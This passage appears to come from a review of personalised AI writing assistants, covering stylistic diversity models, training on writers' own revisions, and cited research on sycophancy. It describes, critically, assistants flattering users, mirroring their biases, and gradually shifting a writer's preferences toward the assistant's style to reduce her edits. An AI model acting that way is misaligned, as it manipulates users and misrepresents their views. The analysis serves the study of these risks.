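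Suppose one writer would like to use contractions 80% of the time and another 20%, and both give their assistants a weight of one half. The table shows how often each would use them if a fixed shared model uses contractions 10% of the time.

| Assistant | Writer A | Writer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| One model, retrained on both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
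| Personalised, half the feedback from the user | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personalised, all the feedback from the user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

A product that gives every user a separate profile but updates every profile from everyone's data has $\rho=0$, so it preserves no more variety than a shared model. In simulations with 100 writers, Thejaswi and colleagues found that their measure of diversity tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1.

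The result depends on each writer's preferred style staying fixed while everything else changes, because that fixed preference pulls writers back towards their own style. Some of the evidence described earlier counts against this assumption, since people shifted their opinions after using biased autocomplete and repeated a chatbot's words a few minutes after a game. If writers' preferred styles drifted towards the assistant's, the model would no longer guarantee the result. The simulations also use invented numbers and abstract features, so they can't predict how varied real writing will be. Real personalisation can also fail in a way the model leaves out. When Van Nuenen asked Claude to keep each author's voice, the stories became more alike.

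Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how far people would choose to conform to a fixed shared model. In their account, a writer gains $b$ from being close to the standard style, which readers find easy to follow, loses $c$ from departing from her own style, and gains $\theta$ from standing out. If these values are 3, 1 and 1 for everyone, each writer moves two-thirds of the way to the standard style. The group would do best if each moved only halfway, because every writer who conforms makes it harder for the others to stand out. Moving only halfway would also make diversity 2.25 times as high, by the paper's measure. If $\theta=0$, nobody values standing out, and convergence does no harm. This is a reason not to treat individual satisfaction as proof that a shared assistant is good for everyone, though nobody has estimated the three values for real writers.

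### What approval and old samples can teach

All of these methods need evidence of what a writer wants, and the most convenient evidence is her choices, edits and past texts. Choices can mislead because writers often preferred paragraphs that gave readers a less accurate picture of them. A personalised reward model trained on those choices could learn how much overstatement a writer likes. It would then predict her approval better than a shared reward model, but favour text that represents her less accurately.

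Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that maximising personalisation with today's methods will "almost inevitably" produce models that mirror users' beliefs and biases. They think the danger is greatest on subjective questions, where there are no facts to check the flattery against. The paper is an argument, and "almost inevitably" is too strong, because a system can learn someone's sentence length and greetings from her old emails without any feedback on what she likes. But several of the methods above do learn from users' approval. Many PRISM conversations concern values or controversial subjects, so a description that predicts someone's choices in them may well include her politics.

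However, agreeing with the user means something different when an assistant is helping them write. If a woman asks whether rent control works, an assistant that adjusts its answer to her politics is flattering her. If she asks for help with an article in favour of rent control, the assistant should argue for it, and weakening her position would distort her writing. The assistant could match her stance perfectly and still flatter her by making her seem better informed and more certain than she is, which would be closer to the results on readers' impressions.

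An assistant that learns continuously from the same user can also change that user's preferences. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that nothing in a model's training discourages it from changing how people give ratings, and compare this with research on recommendation systems, where optimising for engagement can alter what people want. A writing assistant could reduce the number of edits a writer makes either by learning her taste or by gradually getting her used to its style.

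Old writing samples avoid much of this if she wrote them without help, but they can lead the assistant to reproduce a style she no longer uses. An assistant trained on a student's essays might keep suggesting a 19-year-old's phrasing to a 30-year-old lawyer. People also write differently to a sister and to a landlord, so their messages to one are a poor guide to how they write to the other. Once she starts using the assistant, her newer texts will contain its sentences. Participants in Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's study accepted more suggestions when the tool imitated them, so a successful personalised assistant may contaminate the samples it learns from faster than an ordinary one.

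### Training for the text the writer would have written

Abdulhai and colleagues propose that the objective should be text similar to what the person would have produced "if they had invested the time and effort to do it themselves", rather than a draft the person likes. That text usually doesn't exist, so they used essays that their writers had revised before ChatGPT was released.

Existing tools could train a model to revise drafts the way their writers do. A developer could collect drafts, have each writer revise her own, and use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to turn the drafts into the revisions. For preference tuning, the writer's revision could be the preferred answer in each pair and a chatbot's revision the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) would then make the writer's version more likely relative to the chatbot's, and no rater would have to judge either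 text. To personalise the model, the developer could include some of the same writer's earlier drafts and revisions in the prompt.

Pairs like these would differ in many ways at once, the same problem that led reward models to confuse jargon with expertise. Because human revisions contain typing errors and chatbots' revisions usually don't, a model could learn to add errors instead of keeping the writer's reasons. Each human revision is also only one of many the writer might have made. A better reward would score claims, stance and style separately and accept any version that kept what the writer kept in her own revision. It would also need a check for reversed claims, because reversing a claim barely changes an ordinary similarity score.

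Reranking paragraphs by predicted stance, as Röttger and colleagues did, already applies this idea to one trait, because it aims for the impression that the writer's own paragraph would have made. Their main study also contains about 4,500 sets of notes, each with a full paragraph by the same person, many more examples than the 86 self-driving car essays. But online participants writing 100 words may not have put in much time or effort. The essay writers had days and an expert's comments, so their revisions come closer to the target, though they are all on one subject.

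The definition also has to specify what "themselves" includes. If someone writing in her second language asked for help with the language, a model that reproduced her best unaided writing would be useless to her. The target for her could be the text she would approve after a human translator had explained each choice. A confident writer who is short of time doesn't need this adjustment. An assistant can't tell from a draft alone which of these writers it is helping, but it could ask the writer.

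Writers preferred ordinary AI paragraphs to those chosen to preserve their stance, so relying on their approval may work against this approach. A company would also need to record what people write before they see the assistant's version, and this unassisted writing will become harder to collect as more people draft everything with a model.
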